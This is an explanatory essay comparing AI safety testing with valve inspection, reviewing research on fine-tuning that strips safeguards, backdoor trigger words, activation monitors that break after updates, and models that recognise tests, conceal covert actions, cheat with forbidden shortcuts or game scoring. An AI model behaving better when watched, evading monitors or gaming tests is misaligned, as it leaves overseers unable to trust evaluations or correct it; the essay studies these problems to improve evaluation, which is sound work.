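A developer who follows users for months learns about a single system only if that system doesn't change in the meantime. A relief valve corrodes and collects dirt even when nobody touches it. A model's weights are a file of numbers, which stays the same through years of use unless somebody edits it. Valve inspectors deal mostly with slow change, while model developers deal with sudden change that they usually cause themselves, so developers can adopt only some of the inspectors' practices.

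### Wear, copying and rollback

Frozen weights don't drift over the years as a valve's opening pressure can. If Heron's developer repeats a test on the same weights in the same configuration two years later, the failure rate should be the same apart from chance, so the reasons to test again come from outside the weights.

This also makes it easier to tell when a flaw began. A developer that finds a flaw in an unchanged system knows it has been there since that version went into service, whereas a plant that finds a stuck valve has to guess when it stuck. The developer therefore has to review every use since that date.

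Copies of a checkpoint are identical, unlike valves from the same factory, so one thorough test covers every copy that runs in the same configuration. The copies also share every flaw. If each of two relief valves on a vessel has an independent 1% chance of sticking, both will stick in about one case in 10,000. If an operator uses one copy of Heron to check another copy's output, an input that causes an error in the first will often cause one in the second, so the check may add much less protection than a second valve would.

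Models are also easier to roll back than equipment. A developer can restore last month's checkpoint exactly, including its known weaknesses, whereas a mechanic can replace a corroded valve but can't return it to its earlier condition. Rollback works only while the developer controls the copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a provider can detect and revoke a harmful fine-tune made through its own service but can do neither once it has published the weights. The provider's evaluation then covers only the original model, not the modified versions. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, cites a count by Sokhansanj of 8,608 Hugging Face repositories that hold models with altered safety training. Such models complied with 74% to 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals.

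### What would count as an as-found test

An as-found test examines a device in the condition it was in during use. Heron's helpful-only version has never served customers, so testing it is not an as-found test, even though both kinds of test come first and can look worse than the later result. It is more like measuring the pressure a boiler could build up with its relief valve blocked, which shows how much protection the boiler needs but not whether the valve worked last year.

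The nearest AI equivalent of an as-found test is a test of the version in service, unaltered, after an incident and before the fix. For Heron it could go like this:

1. Engineers save the weights and the whole configuration, including the system prompt, tools, permissions, memory, filters and serving software.
2. They fix or withdraw the live system.
3. Testers run the incident's prompts on the saved copy many times, because the same prompt can produce different answers.
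4. They run the same tests on the repaired version and record both results.

Repairing a faulty valve means it can no longer be tested in its faulty state, but a developer that saves a copy of a faulty model before changing it can protect users immediately and still test the faulty version later.

Testing also changes a model less than it can change equipment. Opening the Savannah River cooling-water valve removed its fault, but prompting a frozen model doesn't alter its weights, so testers can repeat a test from the same starting state as often as they need. They do have to reset the model's memory and files between tests, because an agent may store something from one test in its memory or change files that the next test uses. Either would be a form of preconditioning.

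A saved copy doesn't include the outside world. If Heron misbehaved because of a web page that has since changed, or because of what another company's agent wrote to it, testers may have to reconstruct those conditions. If the reconstruction fails, not seeing the fault again is only weak evidence that it has gone.

### How far a small change to the weights spreads

Faults can spread in machinery, but engineers have drawings that show what each part does, so a mechanic who replaces a valve's spring can usually list what the spring affects. A language model has no separate component for refusing harmful requests, and training it on one task adjusts weights it also uses for many others.

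Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured the effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, then current models from OpenAI and Meta. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 forbidden uses, and had GPT-4 rate every answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The table gives the share of answers rated 5 before and after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
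| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, with no harmful content | 0% to 87.3% | 0% to 68.2% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly, another ordinary set | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

The first two rows describe attacks. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 10 harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The obedience examples gave the model a new name and trained it to agree to harmless requests, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of these examples.

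The last two rows matter more for the insurer that fine-tunes Heron on claims letters, because nobody in those experiments was trying to remove the safeguards. After a single pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 105 harmful answers in 330, up from about 18, and Llama 2 gave 53, up from 1. Both increases are far larger than chance could explain. Malware and fraud were among the worst-affected categories, so a quick retest on a few other subjects could have missed the damage.

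Qi and colleagues also tried mixing examples of refusal into the training data. With Alpaca, this lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the original 5.5%. The models are obsolete and OpenAI may have improved its fine-tuning service since, so these figures are not estimates for a current product.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that the effect could spread much further. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, reports that they fine-tuned several models on programming answers that contained security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

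The control with teaching material suggests that the flawed code alone did not cause the wider misbehaviour, and that the apparent purpose of the answers also mattered. A developer that screened training data only by topic would have had little reason to expect this misbehaviour, and would have missed most of it if it then retested only the model's programming.

Researchers chose the training data in both of these experiments. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead audited published models. They tested 14 small models from two families, Llama and Qwen, on 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total. They also looked at sets of five larger models, with 8 billion and 27 billion weights. They compared each fine-tuned model with the instruction-trained model its family started from, on scales where a higher score is safer or better.

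The eight Llama derivatives scored 4.9 points lower on safety on average. Seven got worse and one, Vikhr-Instruct, improved by 6.2 points. The average is sensitive to one model that had never had instruction training and scored 17.5 points lower. Without it, the average fall is about 3.1 points, and the average decline on tests of help with cyberattacks shrinks from 4.8 points to 0.6. The group also includes a model whose makers had deliberately removed its refusals. In the Qwen family, safety did not fall on average, and the main deterioration was that models refused harmless requests more often.

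This is better evidence about ordinary practice than the earlier experiments, although Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models, so their sample wasn't random. It suggests that fine-tuning often weakens safety somewhat and occasionally a lot, but it doesn't justify assuming that every fine-tuned model is unsafe.

CyberXP_Agent, a derivative built for cybersecurity work, shows why a single safety score can mislead. Its safety score fell by 2.0 points, its score on the cyberattack tests rose by 16.2, and its score for knowledge and reasoning fell by 9.9. The improvement on the cyberattack tests could mean that the model had become more careful or worse at following the prompts.

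Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that some fine-tuned models gave incoherent answers to safety prompts and that automated judges rated these answers unreliably. Whether a model seemed less safe after fine-tuning could depend on the benchmark and the judge. They recommend measuring a fine-tuned model's capability alongside its safety. The insurer should therefore check that its copy of Heron can still do the claims work before treating a low rate of harmful answers as evidence of safety.

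### Monitors that go out of date

A change to a model's weights can also disable the monitors used to oversee it. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A developer can train a small classifier to detect signs of a problem, such as a harmful request, in these activations. Running this classifier takes much less compute than running a second model that processes all the text. But the classifier is trained on activations from one particular set of weights, and developers often leave it unchanged when they update the weights.

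Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained monitors on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and then tested the same monitors after 12 kinds of update. The four monitors were for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan trained each one five times on each of six layers, which gave 2,520 results.

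Some updates used quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision to save memory. For others, Duan trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to change how the model behaves. The measure was AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen dangerous example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for one that guesses.

| Update | Results | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
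| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization by two methods that convert only the weights | 240 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Adapter added to the model | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| The same adapters merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter trained on a quantized model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

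The gap between quantization and learned updates is wide enough to be convincing, but the 1,680 results for learned updates come from only eight trained adapters, six of which Duan tested twice, once separately and once merged. Results from the same adapter are not independent, so the true margins of error are wider than the published ones. As a check, Duan trained additional adapters for refusal, and they had similar effects.

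A small drop in AUC can also accompany damage that matters in practice. A monitor that screens millions of conversations has to keep false alarms rare. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless examples, the share of dangerous examples the high-stakes monitor caught fell by about 12 percentage points after a typical update, although its AUC fell by only 0.014.

Bakker and Louizos ran a similar test on two Qwen models in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) and found the same ordering. Ordinary monitors lost 0.2 to 3.6 points on a 100-point scale after quantization, and 4.8 to 9.8 after small amounts of refusal training. The 3.6-point loss, in the smaller model, shows that the effect of quantization isn't always negligible.

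The two studies differ on which monitors are fragile. Duan's steadiest monitor, which detects requests that a model should refuse, had a large drop in only 7.9% of results, compared with 57.1% for the private-information monitor. Bakker and Louizos used prompts from the same public test, XSTest, and saw substantial losses after every learned update. So even if a type of monitor held up well in somebody else's experiment, a developer can't safely skip the check on it.

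Both studies offer a repair. Duan realigned the updated model's activations with the original's, which requires no new labelled examples, and this restored all 111 damaged monitors in the repair test. The information the monitors needed was evidently still in the activations, but encoded differently. Bakker and Louizos instead describe each prompt by how its activations differ in direction from those of a fixed set of reference prompts. Monitors built this way lost between 0.1 and 4.2 points after refusal training. Their method is less dependable when a developer replaces the whole model. A monitor that predicted when a model would answer maths problems incorrectly did little better than guessing after Bakker and Louizos moved it to a model from another family.

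A developer that finds an outdated monitor should treat it like a faulty gauge in a plant and distrust the absence of alarms since the last update. A monitor that still works after the model is quantized doesn't prove that the quantized model behaves as safely as the original, because neither study was designed to measure that.

### Looking inside the weights

Engineers could find the likely cause of the cooling-water valve's fault with a microscope. A developer can read every number in a model's weights, but nobody can yet reliably predict the model's behavior from them.

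Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, built a scanner that checks a model's activations for signs of safety training. It runs pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests through the model, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse, and measures how far apart the activations are. If safety training is intact, the activations for harmful requests should be clearly separate from those for harmless ones. A scan takes less than a minute, and the model doesn't have to answer the requests.

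The scanner classified 10 of 14 models (71%) correctly when Messenger set its thresholds without using the model under test. With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 92%. The scanner caught a standard version of Mistral-7B that carried no warning and complied with 95% of harmful requests, but it missed DarkIdol, which complied with 97%. DarkIdol's activations looked as orderly as those of a properly trained model, and comparing them with the original model's didn't reveal the change either.

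Messenger also explains why a simpler check, comparing cryptographic hashes (short codes calculated from files), doesn't solve the problem. Matching hashes can confirm that a copy is exact, but quantizing the model or converting it to another format changes its hash, so a mismatch could mean either a routine conversion or sabotage.

Tests of behaviour can miss different problems, such as harmful answers that only certain words trigger. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that each ended in three trigger words, together with 100 examples of refusal. The trained model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of test instructions without the trigger words, close to the original model's 1.8%. When the trigger words were added, it gave harmful answers to 63.3%. A tester who didn't know the words would probably have passed this model in an as-left test. Scans and behavioural tests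 can each catch problems that the other misses, but a model could pass both and still be unsafe.

### Different behaviour from the same weights

An AI system can change even if its weights stay the same. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, the unmodified GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to between 0% and 5.5% of the same 330 instructions, depending on the system prompt. Developers normally know when they have edited a prompt, but they can more easily overlook changes in the software and hardware that run the model.

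In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic attributed a decline in the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025 to three faults in its infrastructure.

The first began on August 5, when a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic made this worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Some users were affected more than others, because once a user had reached a wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

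The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. It was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chips. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. In August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, which exposed a deeper bug it had been hiding.

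Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and releases changes to a small group first, but its evaluations did not detect the deterioration that users were reporting. This is unsurprising, because a fault that affects few requests can change a score by less than chance does. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, chance alone can move that score by about 2.5 points either way. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can lower the score by at most 0.8 points, even if every affected answer is wrong. If the test requests go to healthy servers, the fault won't change the score.

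The compiler bug was also hard to observe. It could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so inspection could alter the fault. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 despite a long investigation, and reversed the change there as a precaution. A saved copy of the weights would not have been enough for an as-found test of this fault.

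The case shows that an evaluation result for a model's weights may not hold on every machine that runs them, although Anthropic described poorer answers rather than safety failures. Anthropic responded by building more sensitive tests and running them continuously on its production systems, which is the right place to look for such faults.

### Systems that learn or remember

The comparison so far applies to models whose weights stay fixed between deliberate updates. Some systems instead change as they work, much as equipment wears with use.

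The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Security professionals often object when it refuses their requests, and many have good reasons for making them. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it may learn to comply when they object. After six months it refuses less often, although nobody has attacked it and no engineer has released an update, so the pre-launch test results no longer describe the model in use.

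This is an illustration, not a measurement. According to the January 2026 essay, learning of this kind was still some way off for the largest models. Memory is a milder problem, according to the essay, because an operator can delete a stored document but can't reliably remove one lesson from the weights.

That distinction is useful, but it may make memory sound easier to repair than it is. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that update their own memory, tools, skills or working procedures, drawing on a pool of 683 papers. It emphasises that harmless information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely than its source intended.

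Suppose a manager at the insurer tells Heron, "The checking system is down, so approve claims under £500 without it." Heron stores a note that claims under £500 need no check. A week later, it writes a procedure for small claims based on the note and shares it with other agents. The manager's instruction was reasonable as a temporary measure, but deleting the note now would leave the procedure and its copies in place.

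Chen and colleagues found plenty of work on keeping bad information out of an agent's memory and on blocking its immediate effects. They found little on repairing everything derived from that information, or on checking that the problem doesn't return once the agent starts learning again. To show that a repair worked, an operator has to consider every place where the bad information might reappear.

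These systems are again more like equipment. Identical copies of Heron will diverge as they serve different offices, just as identical valves age differently in clean and dirty pipes. Testing one copy no longer covers the rest, so the operator needs as-found results from a sample, each taken before anyone clears the copy's memory. A copy's age is also a poor guide to when it needs testing, because one strange conversation may change it more than a month of routine claims.

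The Oxford essay suggests limiting how far a learning system may drift from the version that passed, and evaluating it again once it crosses the limit. A regular set of behavioural tests seems a better measure of drift than the sum of the changes in the weights, even though the tests can miss rare failures. The sum would be simple to calculate, but the experiments on fine-tuning and quantization suggest that it would be a poor warning sign. Five training steps on 10 examples were enough to make Llama 2 give harmful answers half the time, while quantization, which alters nearly every weight slightly, left most monitors working.

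Another concern in the essay is that a system that learns continuously will also learn from its evaluations. Unlike a plant inspector, a developer can address this by copying the system, including its memory, testing the copy and then deleting it.

### Updates with a mathematical guarantee

Testing after every update would be less of a burden if a developer could prove in advance that certain updates were harmless. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this, though so far only on a small scale.

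They look for a region *T* around the current weights in which every possible set of weights meets a chosen standard. If *φ* measures how badly a model does on an example and *δ* is the worst acceptable average, the condition is

E[*φ*(*θ*′, *x*, *y*)] ≤ *δ* for every set of weights *θ*′ in *T*

where the average runs over inputs *x* and correct answers *y* from the original task. In the experiments, *φ* was the error rate.

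In its simplest form, the region is a range for each weight. The developer adjusts the ranges to be as wide as possible, while a program carries them through the network layer by layer and calculates the worst error that any combination of weights inside them could cause. The developer can then train on any new data by any method. If training moves a weight outside its range, the software resets it to the nearest edge. For example, if a weight's range is 0.35 to 0.47 and training moves it to 0.52, the software resets it to 0.47. Error on the old task therefore can't exceed the calculated worst case, even if the new data came from an attacker.

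The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The measure has to have a known minimum and maximum. The developer has to check it on independent held-out examples that come from the same source as the inputs the system will meet. And because those examples are only a sample, the calculated error has to be below *δ* by a margin. With *N* examples and a probability *β* of being wrong, the margin for an error rate is

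√(ln(1/*β*) / 2*N*)

With 1,000 examples and *β* at 5%, this comes to 3.9 percentage points, so the worst calculated rate in the region has to be 6.1% or less to guarantee an error rate of at most 10%. The formula requires many more examples when the guarantee is for rare failures. Guaranteeing at most one failure in 1,000 would take about 1.5 million examples, even if none of them failed anywhere in the region. The 3/*n* rule would need only about 3,000 in that case, which means that the choice of formula accounts for much of the requirement.

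One experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Another used ResNet18, an image classifier, and updated only its last layer after the first task. In the language experiments, the researchers froze existing models and updated a single layer on top, which used the models' text representations to detect hate speech or judge whether a review was positive. The method's guarantees held, and its accuracy often matched that of ordinary techniques, but no experiment changed any weights inside a language model.

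The method will be hard to scale up. The calculated worst case becomes more pessimistic as a network gets deeper and wider, and the early layers may end up with ranges so narrow that they can hardly change. A guarantee about an average also offers little protection against attackers, who pick the inputs on which the model does worst, and it doesn't cover a new system prompt or a fault in the serving software. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a company could let customers fine-tune its model within the safe region. That could work on the company's own servers, but anyone who has the weights can skip the step that puts them back in range. The insurer could use the method today for a small classifier that sorts claims using Heron's text representations, but would still have to retest Heron itself after fine-tuning.

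## Whether a model behaves the same under test and in use

When the insurer retests its copy of Heron, it assumes that the copy will treat real claims the way it treated the test claims. This may be wrong because a model, unlike a valve under inspection, can respond to being measured. An invented claim, a simulated database or an oddly convenient temptation can look different from the real thing, and the model may behave differently if it notices. A model's ability to tell that it is in a test is called evaluation awareness.

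All three views of sign-off depend on a model behaving the same under test and in use. If a model underperforms on an early capability test because it recognises the test, its developer will choose precautions that are too weak. Testing the exact release candidate rules out differences in the weights and configuration, but the same model can still work more carefully for a tester than for a customer. Evidence from real use avoids the problem. But developers want some of that evidence before release, so they replay or simulate real work, and a model may recognise the simulation.

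### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Suppose a model called Heron is fixing code in a test and finds a password it has no permission to use. Its internal activity may differ from what it would be in a real session, it may write in its reasoning that this looks like a test, and it may leave the password alone for that reason. These are three separate effects, although people often confuse them. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without behaving any differently.

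Let *t* be the share of test runs that Heron treats as tests, and *u* the share of real sessions that it wrongly treats as tests. Let *r*₁ be its rate of misbehaviour when it treats a situation as a test, and *r*₂ the rate when it treats it as real. If the tasks are otherwise the same, then

rate in use − rate in testing = (*t* − *u*) × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

If *t* is 80%, *u* is 10%, *r*₁ is 2% and *r*₂ is 10%, the rate is 3.6% in testing and 9.2% in customer use. The gap disappears if Heron can't tell tests from real work, or if telling them apart doesn't change what it does. The gap can also be negative, when a model behaves worse in tests. Counting Heron's remarks about tests is only a way of estimating *t*, and the estimate will be too low if Heron often recognises tests without saying so.

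Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Researchers can measure how well a model recognises tests by asking it to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and can count the mentions of testing in its reasoning. To show that recognising a test affects behaviour, they have to change whether the model classifies the situation as a test or as real use while keeping the task the same, or compare a test with closely matched real work.

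### How often models recognise tests, and how often they say so

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use, and asked up to five questions about each. Given a random test and a random real session, the models rated the test as more test-like in 76% to 89% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

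These figures measure how well models can sort finished transcripts when asked, but a model that can do this may not think about tests in the middle of a job. The models also often called real work a test. In one experiment with transcripts based on real coding sessions, they did so between 41% and 60% of the time, depending on which company's model had done the coding. A high rate of "this is a test" answers is therefore weak evidence that a model recognizes tests, unless its rate on real work is much lower.

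Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes AISI results that distinguish between the model recognising a test and mentioning that it is one. AISI placed the model in simulated work as a research assistant at an AI company and watched for attempts to sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

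| AISI's measurement | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions of testing, without a prompt to do so | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Correct choice of the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Identification of a single test conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than the older models but mentioned them less in its written reasoning, so anyone who read only that reasoning would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen. The middle row is the most reliable because the model had to choose between two conversations, so calling everything a test would not improve its score.

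AISI found no sabotage, but cautioned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, might wait until it was confident of escaping notice, or might behave differently because it recognised the test. In Apollo Research's tests, the same model often remarked that it was being evaluated, and Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because of those remarks. The contrast with AISI's 2.3% suggests that the rate of such remarks depends on the test as well as the model, so a rate from one test can't be carried over to others.

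Open models show the same gap between their internal activity and their written answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a pattern of internal activity in six models that separated test prompts from ordinary chat well above chance, at least in the best layer of each. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness of being tested, and the strength of the pattern hardly predicted which answers contained one. The pattern may partly reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and chat.

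### Whether recognition changes what a model does

In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often the model took covert actions, meaning misbehaviour that it concealed. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about testing, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. The starting rates probably differ because the first experiment began with reasoning that mentioned a test and the second with reasoning that did not.

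This is good evidence of cause and effect because the researchers changed the remarks themselves instead of waiting for them to appear. But the evidence covers only one model, which is now old, and editing a chain of reasoning may change more than the belief being targeted.

By contrast, the more recent *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in a test than in real use. It compared results from an OpenAI test of whether agents respect warnings with similar moments in real use of Codex, the company's coding tool. The gaps between test and real use ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned testing in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

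A model's success depended on what it thought the test was for. In runs where it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. In runs where it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, which means ignoring malicious instructions planted in a document or tool, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. A model that mistakes a warning for a planted instruction would presumably ignore it. When Hsu and Arnesen then varied the prompt, telling the agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions.

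The tests matched real cases only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Even so, the result means that *r*₁ in the formula is a mixture of several rates, one for each thing the model might infer the test is about. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that the models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore fairly compare a candidate with its predecessor, even though its scores were poor estimates of behaviour in real use.

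At least one model seems to behave differently when simply told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a programming task with a forbidden shortcut, then added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

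Fable 5.2 also cheated in about 10% of runs across a wider set of planted temptations, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it exploited accidental flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming problem. peralice tentatively suggests that the improvement applies mainly to temptations that look like traps. The evidence is limited because the tests took only a couple of days, the added line was much blunter than the cues in a normal evaluation, and there was only one ordinary problem. But if peralice is right, a developer that relied on planted temptations would overestimate how much more honest the new version is.

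Anthropic has its own evidence that awareness of being tested affects this model's choices. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). For the system card, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

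cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card says little about whether these choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. The objection is fair. The 43% shows that awareness often plays a part, but a reader who wants to adjust the audit's results needs *r*₂ − *r*₁, and the card doesn't supply it. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra likewise reports more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

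### More realistic tests, and tests built from real use

Evaluators' most obvious response is to make tests harder to recognise. In Anthropic's automated audit, one model plays the users and tools that another model deals with, working from several hundred outlines of worrying situations. A filter checks for needlessly unrealistic moves. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also gave the auditing model a small library of real internal transcripts, code and documents, and expected this to produce sabotage scenarios almost indistinguishable from real high-stakes work. Anthropic still concluded in the model's system card that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use.

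More capable models are better at noticing signs of a test, such as tool responses that contradict each other, synthetic data, and obstacles that someone seems to have placed on purpose. OpenAI warns that a setting that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so a developer can't assume that a test that was realistic last year is still realistic.

Tests built from real sessions have an advantage because real people wrote the requests. When Williams and colleagues replayed coding sessions, a judge model could hardly tell the simulated sessions from real ones, whereas Opus 4.6 picked out AISI's simulations 80% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of replay, since ordinary coding sessions contain few chances to sabotage anything. To see how Heron would respond to such a chance, a tester usually has to insert one, and the insertion may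 reveal that the session is a test.

Replay can also leave traces of the model that handled the original conversation. Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of real conversations with new ones and found that the choice of original model still affected how test-like the conversations looked. A developer that replays an old Heron's sessions on a new version should therefore check whether the new version recognises them. Badly simulated tools can also make a conversation look like a test, even when the user's words are genuine.

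Anthropic treats realistic tests as useful but insufficient. Its 2026 Risk Report describes tests that start from real internal transcripts and run on realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and it plans to rely on other lines of argument alongside these tests. One such line is monitoring after release, which can show how much a model's behaviour in use differs from its behaviour under test, but only after customers have encountered the difference.

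### Examining a model's internal activity during a test

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for signs that it recognizes it is being tested without saying so. Apollo reports that in tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8%. A newer method that translates activations into text showed signs of awareness 16% of the time. These rates and the 43% for Mythos 5.2 come from different methods, so they can't be read as a trend.

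Researchers can also test this by steering, which means altering the model's activations. They find a pattern that distinguishes tests from real use, suppress it while the model works, and see whether its behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6, the model cooperated modestly more often with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and other results changed little. Anthropic judged that an Opus 4.6 much less aware of being tested would still behave far better than Opus 4.1, and only slightly worse than it did in testing.

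The increase may mean that awareness of testing had made the model behave better than it would for customers. Alternatively, checking for a test may be part of how the model spots suspicious requests, in which case it would help in real use too and the test results would be about right. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thinks it should not be very hard to find out which explanation is correct. He adds that steering reduced the model's remarks about tests but, at least on some measures, had much less effect on its unspoken awareness. If so, the steered model still recognised many of the tests, and the true effect of awareness could be larger than the measured increase.

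Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found a reason why steering can err in the opposite direction. In open models, they identified the 5,000 neurons (individual units in the network) whose activity changed most when the model wrote about being tested. Holding each of these neurons at its average value from other sentences reduced the share of answers that mentioned testing from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to 1.4% or less.

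In one model, QwQ-32B, suppressing the neurons linked to mentions of testing also reduced refusals of harmful requests, even in answers that would never have mentioned a test. The loss of those mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. Many of the same neurons also feed directly into the internal pattern that produces refusals. When the researchers preserved that contribution and suppressed the rest, about half of the lost refusals returned, while mentions of testing stayed rare. The steering had partly disabled the model's refusals as well as its awareness of being tested, so a test that uses such steering can make a model look more dangerous than it would be in use.

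Outside evaluators can rarely run these experiments, because the experiments require editing a model's reasoning or activations. Apollo wants developers to give outside evaluators the same access as in-house teams, which is reasonable, though Apollo would benefit from it. It also argues that evaluators without this access should assume that a model's awareness of being tested materially affects every result. That goes further than the evidence, since several of the measured effects are small.

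### Training that resembles the test

Training can also lead to a misleading pass. If a developer trains Heron on scenarios much like those in its safety tests, Heron may learn to respect limits in general, or only in situations that resemble those scenarios. Its test score would be the same in both cases. Feng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which knowledge about how evaluations work made models refuse more often and score higher on safety.

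A model can learn about a test scenario from its training data without anyone intending it. In December 2024, researchers published an experiment in which a fictional company called Jones Foods instructed a model to play down animal welfare. When Anthropic gave an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 a prompt in the same format but with no mention of the company, the snapshot sometimes referred to the Jones Foods instructions anyway, and then rejected them. The final model rarely mentioned them, but a tool that turns its activations into text still produced descriptions of the scenario, often with the month of publication. A good result on that scenario would now partly reflect text in the model's training data.

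A model's awareness of being tested can also grow during training unrelated to safety tests. Feng and colleagues found that mentions of testing rose sharply in the OLMo 3 family of open models after the last training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. Heidari and colleagues found the internal distinction between testing and use in OLMo models before any of that training, so the later stages seem to strengthen the distinction and make the models more likely to express it.

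This resembles preconditioning, in which work done before a test hides the condition the equipment was in. But a greased valve moves more freely both on the test stand and in the plant, until the grease wears off. Heron has the same weights in the laboratory and in service, but it responds differently to test inputs and service inputs. A rule against changing the system between the test and the release therefore would not help. Even an as-found test of a frozen copy can give the wrong answer if the copy detects that an incident is being reconstructed.

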